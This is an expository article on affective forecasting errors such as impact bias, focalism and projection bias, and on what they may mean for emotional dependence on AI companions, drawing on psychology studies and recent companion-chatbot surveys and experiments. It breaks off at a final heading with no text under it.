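# Impact bias and emotional dependence on AI companions, and what forecasting errors imply for consent and disclosure rules

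## Forecasts of feeling and dependence on AI companions

An affective forecast is a person's prediction of how they will feel in the future. People make one whenever they choose something for how it will make them feel, such as talking to an AI system for company. Psychologists have studied these forecasts since the 1990s and have found that people tend to expect feelings to be stronger and last longer than they turn out to. Some users of AI companions later find it hard to do without them, and errors in their forecasts may be part of the reason. They may have expected too much when they began, or they may have underestimated how attached they would become. The difference matters for disclosure rules, which give people information before they choose, because a warning against one mistake may not prevent the other.

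### How forecasts of feeling go wrong

Many large choices rest at least partly on an affective forecast, in which people imagine an outcome and predict how it will make them feel. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) gives the examples of choosing a spouse, choosing a career and deciding to give money to a local homeless shelter. People are good at predicting whether something will be pleasant or unpleasant. But to weigh a benefit against its drawbacks, they also need to know how intense the feeling will be and how long it will last, which they predict much less reliably.

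Suppose someone buying a new car expects that in six months it will be adding three points to their happiness on a ten-point scale, but it is then adding only one. The forecasting error is the predicted feeling minus the experienced feeling, here 3 − 1 = +2. A positive error means the person overestimated the strength of the feeling. Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how intense or how lasting a future feeling will be. Durability bias is the part of impact bias that concerns how long the feeling lasts. For example, the buyer may correctly predict how happy the car will make them in the first week but overestimate its effect in the sixth month.

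One cause of the error is focalism, thinking only about the event and neglecting everything else that will be happening in one's life at the time. The buyer pictures the car and leaves out the deadline at work and the leaking roof. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, describe people as considering such an event "in a vacuum". Another cause is immune neglect, the failure to foresee how well one will cope with a bad event and explain it away, which Gilbert and colleagues demonstrated in *Immune neglect* (1998). Wilson and colleagues note that immune neglect can account only for overestimates of misery, because this coping works on bad feelings. Focalism can inflate a forecast of either kind. Of these two causes, then, only focalism can inflate the forecast of someone looking forward to having a companion, while both can inflate the forecast of someone dreading the loss of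 one.

Something can benefit people even when their forecast error is positive. *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review by the Happier Lives Institute, cites a study of kidney patients who predicted that a transplant would raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100 within a year. Afterwards they put the gain at 15, so the error was +10, but the transplant still helped them a good deal.

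For bad feelings, the error is the expected strength of the feeling minus its actual strength. If a person expects a loss to hurt at 8 out of 10 and it hurts at 5, the error is +3. On a happiness scale, the same mistake would give a negative error. When strength is used for both good and bad feelings, a positive error always means the feeling was weaker than expected, and a negative error means it was stronger.

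Wilson and Gilbert say that people underestimate their future feelings less often than they overestimate them, and they connect underestimates with predictions about craving that people make while calm or satisfied. Shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. People addicted to heroin who have just injected it underestimate how much they will crave it once they are without it. A closely related mistake is projection bias, in which people expect their future tastes to stay close to their current ones. The ice cream and heroin examples both concern wanting something again, which is closer to dependence than the pleasure of a new car is, though neither involves chatbots.

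### What companion AI is and how many people use it

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) defines AI companions narrowly, as conversational systems built for ongoing, emotionally meaningful relationships, such as Replika and Character.AI. Many people get something similar from software that wasn't designed for it. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 people in China who had emotional exchanges with an AI system, 35 of whom described the relationship as romantic. The two systems they used most were Doubao and DeepSeek, both general-purpose assistants, followed by the companion app Talkie. A wider definition is therefore more useful for this subject, one that counts as companion AI any conversational AI system that a person uses for ongoing social or emotional connection, whether or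 not its makers built it for that.

The wide definition groups different kinds of products together. De Freitas describes surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship they rated. A finding about one group may therefore not apply to the other.

It also covers incidental use, which is emotional use that grows out of ordinary tasks without any decision to seek a companion. For example, someone asks an assistant for help with a cover letter, mentions that the job search is getting them down, and comes back the next evening to talk about that.

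Estimates of how many people use AI in this way depend heavily on the question asked. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, and one in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts the figure for companionship at 4%. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, draws on a May survey from Elon University and classes 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users". That category includes anyone who has used a language model to amuse themselves, as two thirds of the group had. A fifth of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI for companionship when lonely, which is close to Pew's figure.

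*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion. In most of those countries, they were more likely to rate the companionship as middling than as either good or poor.

### Dependence, attachment and heavy use

Emotional dependence means continued reliance on a companion AI for emotional needs, with distress at losing it and difficulty cutting down. None of the figures above counts people who are dependent in this sense. A person who practises Spanish with a chatbot for two hours a day, and could stop tomorrow, is a heavy user but not dependent. Another person may be fond of a chatbot, give it a name and look forward to talking to it each evening, yet hardly miss it during a two-week holiday. In the Elon survey, 36% of companion users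 used a chatbot every day and 31% considered theirs a friend, but only 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, while 36% said they would not miss it at all.

Attachment is harder to separate from dependence because the two share a symptom, separation distress. De Freitas takes four markers from attachment theory, a branch of psychology that began with the bond between infants and their carers. An attached person tries to stay close to the attachment figure, suffers when it is gone, turns to it for comfort when upset, and draws enough security from it to go out and do other things. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four, though the evidence for the last is the thinnest, and that such attachment can be good for them. Most people would say the same of attachment to a friend. A dependent person also keeps relying on the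 companion and has trouble using it less, even when they want to.

Questionnaires capture this only in part. Early ones borrowed their items from scales for attachment between people. Chen and colleagues instead based a 20-item questionnaire on their interviews and tested it on 673 Chinese users. The answers fell into four groups: emotional realism (the sense that the AI's care is real), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. Difficulty cutting down is not a separate dimension, and the researchers did not assume that a bond is healthy or unhealthy, so a high score indicates a strong bond but not necessarily dependence. Studies also use the word "dependence" differently. In the interviews, Chen and colleagues grouped attachment and separation anxiety under "emotional dependence", and 42 of the 52 people showed some of it. Only people who already had an emotional connection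 with an AI could take part, so the proportion cannot be generalized to all users.

Another problem with measuring separation distress is that the easiest way to ask about it is to have people imagine the loss. Chen and colleagues asked their interviewees how they would feel if their entire chat history disappeared and the AI no longer remembered them. The Elon question about missing the chatbot has the same form. In a survey De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked to consider, though less than a pet. These answers are all affective forecasts, so if people overestimate how much a loss will hurt, such surveys will make users look more dependent than they are.

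### Starting, continuing and leaving

Users of AI companions make at least three decisions, and each involves a different forecast. When they start, they predict how much good the companion will do them and, if they think about it at all, how attached they will get. When they continue, they predict how the next month or so will go, but this decision is seldom deliberate. They make it by opening the app again. When they consider leaving, they predict how much they will miss the companion.

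| Decision | What the person forecasts | Error that could lead towards dependence | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Comfort and company | Expecting too much of it | + |
| Starting | Own attachment | Expecting too little of it | − |
| Continuing | Next month's attachment and need | Expecting too little of it | − |
| Leaving | Pain of the loss | Expecting too much of it | + |

Impact bias could affect both the decision to start using an AI companion and the decision to stop. A lonely person who thinks only about the companion may sign up because they expect it to change how their evenings feel for good. Much later, the same narrow focus may lead them to expect that an evening without it would be unbearable, so they stay to avoid a grief that would have been milder or shorter than they feared. People make this error about human relationships too. Wilson and Gilbert include,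 among the established cases, people who overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after a breakup.

Overestimating the pain of losing an AI companion is a more direct route to dependence than overestimating the comfort it will bring, because it gives a person a reason to stay. Expecting too much comfort only gives them a reason to begin, and they have a reason to stop once the companion comforts them less than they had hoped. Inflated hopes can therefore end in dependence only if something else keeps them using the companion after the disappointment.

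Users could become dependent on AI companions because they underestimate how attached they will get. A person who expects to stay detached sees no need to set limits at the start. After a month, they have a better idea of how pleasant the companion is, but they may still have little idea how much they will need it a month later. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. A user may keep wanting the conversations after they have stopped enjoying them much, which a forecast of enjoyment alone would miss.

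All this assumes that people make a forecast when they start using a companion. In incidental use they may not, because they start with some other purpose, such as getting help with a cover letter. They may first make a prediction about the companion when they are already in the habit of talking to it.

Impact bias is an overestimate, yet people who become dependent on AI companions often say that they did not see it coming, which sounds like an underestimate. Impact bias can still be part of the explanation if the two errors concern different feelings. A user can overestimate how much comfort a companion will bring while underestimating how attached they will become, and some months later overestimate how much they would grieve if they lost it. The classic findings also may not transfer directly to AI companions. Wilson and Gilbert describe impact bias as an error that persists even when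 people know what the event is likely to entail, and a new user may have very little idea what using a companion will entail.

Users' later accounts cannot show whether they predicted their feelings accurately. One user quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of psychological well-being that shares its title with the Elon report, wrote that relying too much on character chatbots led them to avoid real connections and left them feeling isolated. This comment describes a change but does not record what the user had expected. Memory is a poor substitute for that record. After their transplants, the kidney patients remembered their earlier quality of life as much lower than they had rated it at the time. In a proper test, people would write down their predictions before they start, then later rate the same feelings on the same scale.

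## How impact bias and focalism work, and how firmly they are established

Psychologists have asked people to forecast how they would feel after elections and football games, then compared the forecasts with how the same people later felt. For break-ups and tenure decisions, the best-known studies compared one group's forecasts with another group's feelings. The results are good evidence that people overestimate how far an event will change their general happiness. The evidence is stronger for bad events than for good ones, and researchers disagree about how much of the error comes from the wording of the questions.

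### From the imagined event to the forecast

Suppose an office worker tries to predict how she will feel a month after losing her job. She imagines the loss and reacts to it emotionally. She then has to adjust that feeling for the passing of a month, for whatever else will be happening by then, and for her own efforts to come to terms with the loss. In *Immune neglect*, Gilbert and colleagues list six reasons why such a forecast can overestimate her distress, each of which affects one of these steps.

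A woman predicting how she would feel if she lost her job may picture the event wrongly. She imagines carrying a box past silent colleagues, but the company may offer her six months' pay and a farewell lunch. Gilbert and colleagues call this mistake misconstrual, and it is hard to avoid when a person has never experienced the event. Her beliefs about how such events feel may also be wrong, and experience does not always correct them, because people remember their past feelings poorly. She may also have a motive to exaggerate how bad she will feel, since expecting the worst prepares her for it.

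People start from their first reaction, which is usually the most intense, and then tend to adjust too little for the passing of time. Focalism adds to the error because the worker leaves her sister's wedding and the course she has signed up for out of her forecast. Immune neglect adds more because she does not foresee that she will soon decide the job was bad for her anyway. Gilbert and colleagues think this kind of coping works best when people do not notice it, which would explain why they leave it out of their forecasts.

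Coping also begins only when distress is strong enough. The Happier Lives Institute lists a related effect, the region-beta paradox, in which intense feelings fade faster than mild ones. The worker might therefore recover from losing her job sooner than from a smaller disappointment that did not hurt enough to make her rethink it.

### Break-ups, tenure and a lost election

In their first study, Gilbert and colleagues asked 571 students in Texas to rate their general happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 who had never been through a break-up predicted an average rating of 3.89 two months after one. The 36 whose relationship had ended within the past two months gave an average rating of 5.42, about the same as those who had never had a break-up. The predictions therefore overestimated the strength of feeling after a break-up by about 1.5 points.

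The same study asked students without a partner how happy they would be six months into a relationship. They predicted 5.79, and students who had been with someone for up to six months rated their happiness at 5.91. The forecasts were accurate for this event, which is the most like gaining a companion of any in these early experiments.

The second study was about tenure, the permanent post that a university grants or refuses an academic after some years. Gilbert and colleagues asked 33 assistant professors to predict how happy they would be after each outcome, and compared the predictions with the happiness reported by 67 people who had already had the decision. For the first five years, the predictions averaged 5.90 with tenure and 3.42 without it. People who had had the decision in the past five years averaged 5.24 if they got tenure and 4.71 if they didn't. Predictions for the five years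 after that were about right. Psychologists often cite this study as a demonstration of impact bias, but only seven people in it had been refused tenure in the past five years.

Both studies compared different people, so the results may have another explanation. Students who take rejection badly may hold on to their partners, which would mean that those who have had a break-up tend to mind it less. Eastwick and colleagues later followed the same people through their break-ups. In the third study, the researchers questioned 57 voters leaving a Texas polling station in 1994 and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost the race for governor, had expected an average of 4.07 and reported 5.33. Supporters of the winner, George W. Bush, had expected 4.90 and reported 4.40, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small.

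The Richards voters also came to think better of Bush. Before the election they rated him 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor and expected to think the same a month later. A month later they rated him 3.60, although he had not yet taken office. As immune neglect predicts, they had not foreseen that they would begin to make the best of the result.

Across the three studies, the average size of the bias, measured as a correlation, was about 0.4 for bad events, which is substantial, and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good events, which is close to zero. Immune neglect would produce this difference because it inflates forecasts only of bad events. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the reason could be simpler, since losing something may seem a bigger event than gaining it.

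They therefore ran laboratory experiments in which coping was easy for some people and hard for others. In one, students received a disappointing personality assessment. Some believed a computer program had produced it, and others believed it came from a team of skilled clinicians, whose verdict is harder to dismiss. A separate group only predicted how they would feel. Across these experiments, people predicted equally lasting distress whether the bad news would be easy or hard to explain away.

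### Football fans and life in California

If focalism inflates forecasts, then getting people to think about what else will be happening in their lives should make their forecasts less extreme. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 88 student football fans at two Virginia universities, a month or two before their teams played each other. About half the students first filled in what looked like an unrelated questionnaire about a day soon after the game. They estimated how long they would spend on ten activities, such as going to class and seeing friends, and then wrote down what they would be doing in each hour of that day.

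All the fans then predicted how happy they would be after a win and after a loss. The diary made no difference to their forecasts for the hours right after the game. But for the next three days, fans who had filled it in expected to be closer to their usual level of happiness. They also expected to think about the game less.

Those milder forecasts were probably more accurate. In a later season, Wilson and colleagues had 263 fans rate their happiness on Mondays or Tuesdays, and the result of Saturday's game made no reliable difference. Some of the fans also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the game.

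A third experiment compared 27 fans' forecasts with how the same fans later felt. Those who had not filled in a diary expected to be 1.43 points above their usual happiness on a nine-point scale the day after their team won, but they were 0.14 below it, an overestimate of 1.57 points. Fans who had filled in the diary expected to be 0.08 above and were 0.54 below, an overestimate of 0.62. The diary seems to have removed more than half of the error, though with so few people, a difference this large between the groups could arise by chance about one time in ten.

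Wilson and colleagues then looked at why the diary works. They asked 73 students to imagine a fatal accident in space. A diary that listed only neutral activities, such as cooking, made forecasts milder by as much as one that included pleasant and unpleasant activities. This suggests that people lower their forecasts because they realise they will be distracted, and that the other activities need not cheer them up. In the last experiment, 62 students imagined the victorious end of a war. Describing a typical weekday beforehand halved the happiness they expected to gain, from 2.16 points to 1.08. Because both events were imaginary, these two experiments show that a diary makes forecasts milder, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

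David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found a similar error, which they called the focusing illusion, in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998). They asked students in the Midwest and in Southern California to rate either their own satisfaction with life or that of a similar student in one of the two regions. The two groups were about equally satisfied, but students in both regions expected Californians to be more satisfied. People comparing the regions think of the weather, which has little to do with how satisfied residents are. Living in California is a lasting condition, like having an AI companion and unlike a football game.

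### The dispute over measurement

In a typical forecasting experiment, researchers ask people to imagine that their candidate has won and to say how happy they will be in general a few days later. After the election, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the election. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that many people take the first question to mean "How happy will I be about the election?" Those people forecast their feelings about the election but later report their general happiness, so the two ratings will differ even if the forecast was right.

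Misreading the question is a different mistake from focalism. Someone affected by focalism understands that the question is about their overall mood but wrongly expects the election to dominate it, while someone who misreads the question may know that the election will hardly affect their mood. People's overall mood can also differ greatly from their feelings about a particular event. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people recorded their moods in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months later, their everyday moods were no different from before, yet when asked about the attacks themselves, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

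Levine and colleagues tested their argument on the 2008 US presidential election, using the answers of 394 students who preferred one of the two candidates. Three weeks before the election, half predicted how happy they would be in general if Barack Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would be about his winning. The wording made almost no difference. Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 and 7.50 on a nine-point scale, and John McCain's supporters averaged 3.01 and 3.06.

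The wording of the second question mattered much more. When students reported their happiness in general, both camps had overestimated their reactions, McCain's supporters by a wide margin. When they reported their happiness about the election result, McCain's supporters had predicted their feelings accurately, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.30 with the general question and 0.89 with the specific one.

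Levine and colleagues also gave the general version of the forecasting question to 99 students and then asked what they had taken it to mean. Depending on how the researchers phrased the options, 75% or 81% said they had thought it was about the election result.

In another experiment, students predicted how they would feel after an exam. Some first answered two extra questions, one about how they would feel about the grade itself and one about whether it would affect their overall mood. These made it clear that the next question was about their happiness in general. Most students did worse than they had expected. Those who answered only the usual question underestimated their happiness by 1.94 points, compared with 0.63 for those who answered the extra questions. The error was about two thirds smaller in the second group, though neither extra question mentioned other events in the students'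 lives.

Levine and colleagues combined the results of 84 studies with 9,870 participants. They measured the bias as the gap between predicted and experienced feelings, divided by the spread of people's ratings. On this scale, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| What people reported | Straight after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

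Only the figure of 0.80 differed reliably from zero. On this evidence, people clearly overestimate only when they report their general mood after they have had time to stop thinking about the event.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*, replied that the analysis left out studies that contradicted it, misclassified some that it included, and mixed in experiments designed to shrink the bias. Without those experiments, their estimate for feelings about an event after a delay rose from 0.37 to 0.53, which did differ reliably from zero. For feelings about an event right after it happened, they recalculated the figure as 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. They also suggested that focalism itself might lead people to misread the question in the new experiments, because someone who expects an event to matter a great deal will assume that the question is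 about it.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) defended their coding and tested the suggestion about focalism in their rejoinder, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. Students who considered the election more important were no more likely to misread the question. They also pointed out that even with Wilson and Gilbert's figures for feelings reported straight after an event, the bias remains larger when people report their general mood after a delay.

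In their meta-analysis, Levine and colleagues list an effect of −0.10 for the Texas study of relationships, which matches the original study's result for only the forecasts about starting a relationship. They seem to have left out the large error in forecasts about break-ups. Including it would have raised the figure of 0.80, so the omission does not help their case, but it suggests that Wilson and Gilbert had some reason to complain about the coding.

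One of their complaints was that the meta-analysis counted a gap of two minutes as a delay, though people would still be thinking about the event. For the rejoinder, Levine and colleagues therefore repeated an experiment from *Immune neglect* in which people read about a child's death. People who had seen only a summary predicted that the full article would make them feel bad, at an average of 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not reliably lower, while those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. The forecast was roughly right immediately after reading but far too high two minutes later. Levine and colleagues take this as support for counting two minutes as a delay, but the result also shows how quickly people can lose a feeling they expected to last.

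### What survives

Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness some time afterwards, but the usual method exaggerates the error. In the exam experiment, a third of the error remained once the question was clear. That remainder is probably a better guide to the size of the bias than the 0.80 in the meta-analysis, at least for mild events.

There is much weaker evidence that people overestimate how intense a feeling will be while they are having it or thinking about its cause. The two experiments that tested this most directly, on the election and the exam, found no overestimate. In the older studies, the estimated bias ranges from zero to medium, depending on who codes them.

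Duration is harder to judge because few studies have measured it directly. In most, people predict how strong a feeling will be on a certain day. Neither the experiments nor the meta-analysis by Levine and colleagues tested whether people can predict how long a feeling will last. Levine and colleagues think errors in predicting how often and how long people will have a feeling may account for most of the impact bias. Wilson and colleagues found an error of this kind when 15 students predicted how often they would be in a good mood after their team won a football game. The students expected 7.80 and reported 6.47. The sample was very small, but the question was about moods in general, so the usual misreading is less likely to explain the result.

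Accurate averages can also hide large individual errors. In the exam experiment, students' forecasts of how they would feel about their grade were right on average, but the correlation between forecast and feeling was only 0.31. Levine and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling that found an average correlation of 0.28 across 16 studies. Some people in such groups overestimate their later feelings, while others underestimate them. The Happier Lives Institute lists a bias in the opposite direction from impact bias, called future anhedonia, the belief that feelings will be less intense in the future than they are now.

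Outside the laboratory, misreading the question can be a real mistake. People deciding whether to buy something ask themselves how it will make them feel, without a carefully worded scale to guide them. They imagine having it, and their answer describes the moments when they will be paying attention to it. If they then choose as though the answer described their whole week, they will be disappointed, even though a psychologist who had asked only about those moments would have found their forecast accurate.

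Levine and colleagues reply that people often choose something for how it will feel in the moment. Someone who buys a concert ticket wants to enjoy the concert and doesn't much care whether it makes them a happier person days later. The overestimate therefore harms only people who were hoping for a lasting change.

### Ways to improve a forecast

Thinking through an ordinary day by filling in a diary is the remedy with the most direct support. It takes a few minutes, and it worked on forecasts about good events as well as bad ones. Wilson and colleagues doubt that it would help as much with life-changing events, which are harder to stop thinking about. The exercise also moves forecasts towards a person's usual mood whether or not they were too extreme, so someone who already underestimates an event's emotional effect will underestimate it even more.

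Relying on someone who has already had an experience can correct both overestimates and underestimates of how it will feel. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), with female students who were about to have a five-minute speed date. Some of the women saw the man's photograph and profile before predicting how much they would enjoy the date. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's forecasting errors were 49% smaller. Even so, the women believed the photograph and profile would be the better guide.

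The method works because the woman making the forecast can use her predecessor's rating, which already reflects what the date was like, without having to imagine the date or correct for anything. However, her predecessor had rated the same five-minute experience she was about to have. A newcomer could learn what the first week with a companion feels like from someone who has used one for a week, but not what the sixth month feels like. Public reviews may also come mostly from people who kept using the product.

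### A newcomer who pictures only the conversations

Suppose someone who lives alone plans to talk to an AI companion for half an hour each evening and expects to feel two points better on a ten-point scale. If Levine and colleagues are right, that may be a fair forecast of how he will feel while he is talking, provided he has imagined the conversations correctly. A beginner may well imagine them wrongly, and this misconstrual could make his forecast too high or too low.

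His forecast will be much less accurate if he takes it to describe his life overall. Half an hour a day is 3.5 hours a week, out of about 112 waking hours. If the conversations lift his mood by two points while they last and have no effect afterwards, they raise his average for the week by 2 × 3.5 ÷ 112, or about 0.06 points. The forecasting error is then about +1.94 points. A pleasant half-hour may carry over into the rest of the evening, which would make the error smaller. He could also reduce the error by writing down what else he will be doing that week.

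The early experiments give two reasons to expect a smaller error than this. Students without a partner accurately predicted the benefit of a relationship, and the average bias for good events across the first three studies by Gilbert and colleagues was close to zero, although assistant professors overestimated how happy tenure would make them in the first five years. A companion also differs from a football game, which ends and is soon forgotten. The newcomer talks with the companion every evening, so other events have less chance to distract him from it.

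According to the focalism account, people overestimate how happy an event will make them because they overestimate how much they will think about it. A new user should therefore think about an AI companion less often than they expected. Someone who is becoming dependent instead thinks about the companion more than they had planned to.

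## Whether people overestimate or underestimate what a companion will do to them

A person's feelings about a companion may grow stronger with use. People tend to expect their tastes to stay the same, a mistake known as projection bias, and an economic model of this bias implies that new users will underestimate how attached they will become. In experiments with chatbots, people underestimated how much a short conversation would relieve their loneliness. But no published study seems to have compared people's forecasts of their own dependence with how dependent they later became.

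### A model of changing tastes

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned projection bias into a formula. It uses the word "state" for whatever affects how much a person values something, such as hunger, habit or attachment. Someone who predicts how they will feel in a future state ends up with a mixture of two values:

forecast = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in today's state

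The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strong the bias is. At 0, the person predicts their future tastes perfectly. At 1, they assume their tastes will not change at all.

Suppose that losing a companion would hurt a new user by 10 points on a 100-point scale today, and by 60 points after three months of use. If her α is 0.6, she predicts today that losing it after three months would hurt by 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30 points. She realises that she will grow attached, so her forecast is higher than 10, but it is only half of the actual 60.

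The forecasting error then simplifies to α × (today's value − future value). For her, that is 0.6 × (10 − 60) = −30. The error is zero for a user who never becomes attached, and it gets larger the more a user's attachment grows. If the model is right, the people most likely to become dependent also make the least accurate forecasts.

Suppose losing the companion after one month would hurt the same woman by 35 points, and losing it after two months would hurt her by 50. If she predicts at each of those times how losing it at three months would feel, she starts from a different state each time.

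| When she makes the forecast | Pain if she lost it that day | Forecast for month three | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 30 | −30 |
| After one month | 35 | 45 | −15 |
| After two months | 50 | 54 | −6 |

Her forecast gets better because her current state moves closer to the one she is predicting. But by the time the forecast is nearly right, she has already formed most of the attachment, and she may struggle to keep a limit that would have been easy to set in the first week.

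Projection bias can also make people overestimate how much they will enjoy a companion. Suppose the conversations give her 50 points of pleasure in the first week, when they are new, and 20 points three months later. With the same α, she predicts 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 38, an overestimate of 18 points. If her enjoyment fades while her attachment grows, the same bias can therefore make her overestimate her future enjoyment and underestimate her future attachment.

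The formula describes someone who knows what state she will be in but misjudges how it will feel. A newcomer could make a different mistake and assume she is not the sort of person who gets attached to software. Her forecast would also be too low, but a better sense of how attachment feels would not correct it. She would need to know how often people like her become attached.

### Craving and phone use

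People who have just injected heroin underestimate their later craving, as the model predicts. Badger and colleagues found a similar error when they asked people in treatment for heroin addiction to choose between money and an extra dose of buprenorphine, the substitute they were taking. In one stage the extra dose would come days later, so craving at the time of the choice should not have affected its value, but people still valued it more if they were craving when they chose. When they were craving and could have the dose at once, they valued it at a median of $75, according to a summary in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

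Opioid craving has a physical side that missing a chatbot probably lacks, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Phone use is a closer comparison. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports an experiment with about 2,000 US adults whose phones recorded their time on social media and similar apps. The researchers paid some participants to use these apps less for a few weeks, and those participants still used them less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the use is partly a habit.

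Participants hardly cut down when they learned that they would later be paid to use the apps less, even though weakening the habit early would have made the money easier to earn. They also slightly underestimated how much they would use the apps in the following weeks. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. They estimate that these problems cause 31% of social media use.

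The error in predicted use was small, but these people had owned phones for years and could base a forecast on last week's use. Someone starting with a companion has no such record. Still, the experiment suggests that people can predict their use fairly well when a researcher asks and yet underestimate the habit when they pick up the phone.

Projection bias matters for companions only if using one changes what people want. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among those who talked about personal matters, the preference for discussing such matters with an AI rose by 11.6% and the preference for a human fell by 10.3%. Preferences hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal topics. The results do not show whether participants expected these changes.

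### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison so far between what people expect from a companion and what they get. In April 2023 the researchers recruited 601 people online and assigned them to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A further group talked to a chatbot that the researchers introduced as a person. The chatbot, Jessie, ran on a version of GPT-3 and had instructions to be creative and talkative.

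Before the 15 minutes, people rated whether they would feel less or more lonely afterwards, and less or more connected. Afterwards they rated how they did feel, with the same wording and 100-point scale. The researchers combined the loneliness and connection ratings into one loneliness score, where a value near 50 means no change. Because the forecast and the report used the same question about the same moment, the mismatch that Levine and colleagues criticised in older experiments is much less of a concern here.

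| Activity | People analysed | Expected score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 37.7 | 25.6 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 61.2 | 63.7 |

People expected the chatbot to make them slightly less lonely, and afterwards they reported more than twice as much relief as they had expected. They overestimated how lonely they would feel by 9.1 points, which means they underestimated how much the chatbot would comfort them. Impact bias would have produced the opposite error. Expected and reported loneliness did not reliably differ when people talked to a real person or did nothing.

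YouTube beat expectations by 8.2 points, almost as much as the chatbot, yet it did very little for loneliness. People's ratings of how lonely they felt at that moment fell from 33.5 before using the chatbot to 26.8 afterward, but only from 31.9 to 28.8 with YouTube, a drop that could be due to chance. People may therefore undervalue any pleasant quarter of an hour in front of a screen. If so, only about one of the nine points by which the chatbot beat expectations would have anything to do with companionship.

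The sample is another weakness. De Freitas and colleagues excluded 305 of the 601 participants for failing a question about the kind of ratings they had just given. Most of them seem to have misunderstood the question, perhaps because some of the loneliness items appeared both before and after the activity. When the researchers included these participants, the effect was in the same direction and still statistically significant, so the exclusions probably did not create it. But because of the exclusions, the reported averages come from small groups.

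### A week of conversations

A year later, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. This version of Jessie ran on GPT-4, remembered earlier conversations and was caring without being overly enthusiastic. A separate group of 246 people saw a screenshot of the app, imagined using it for the week and predicted how lonely they would feel before and after each session. Their predictions implied an average drop in loneliness of 4.4 points per session, while the 314 people who completed the week reported an average drop of 5.9 points.

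The evidence for this difference depends on the analysis. The analysis that the researchers had planned in advance accounts for repeated ratings from the same person, and it found no reliable difference overall (p = 0.17). A test that pooled all the ratings did find a difference (p = 0.003), but it counted seven ratings from one person as though they came from seven people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. On each of the seven days, the people who used the companion reported slightly more relief than the other group had predicted, but the difference was not reliable on any single day.

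The comparison also involves different people. De Freitas and colleagues assigned them to groups at random, but 23% of those talking to the companion did not finish the week. If the dropouts left because they disliked the companion, the average for those who remained would be too high. The researchers say that including the dropouts gave similar results.

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the error shrank between the two experiments because ChatGPT had become popular and people had come to expect more from chatbots. The experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure. If the explanation is right, the 2023 underestimate came partly from unfamiliarity, and it could disappear or become an overestimate as people hear more about what companions can do.

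*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the journal version of the paper, renumbers the two experiments from Studies 3 and 4 to Studies 2 and 3. It still concludes from the 15-minute experiment that people underestimate how much a companion relieves their loneliness, but its claim about the relief itself is narrower. The working paper concluded that companions reduce loneliness over a day and a week, while the journal version, as quoted by Stanford Social Innovation Review, refers to "momentary feelings of loneliness".

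*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from UBC Psychology, describes a trial with 296 students in which two weeks of daily chatbot conversations reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Someone who tries a companion once and likes it may therefore overestimate how much a month of use will help, even while underestimating the benefit of the next conversation. This would fit the research on impact bias, where the clearest overestimates concerned general mood.

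### Why conversations exceed expectations

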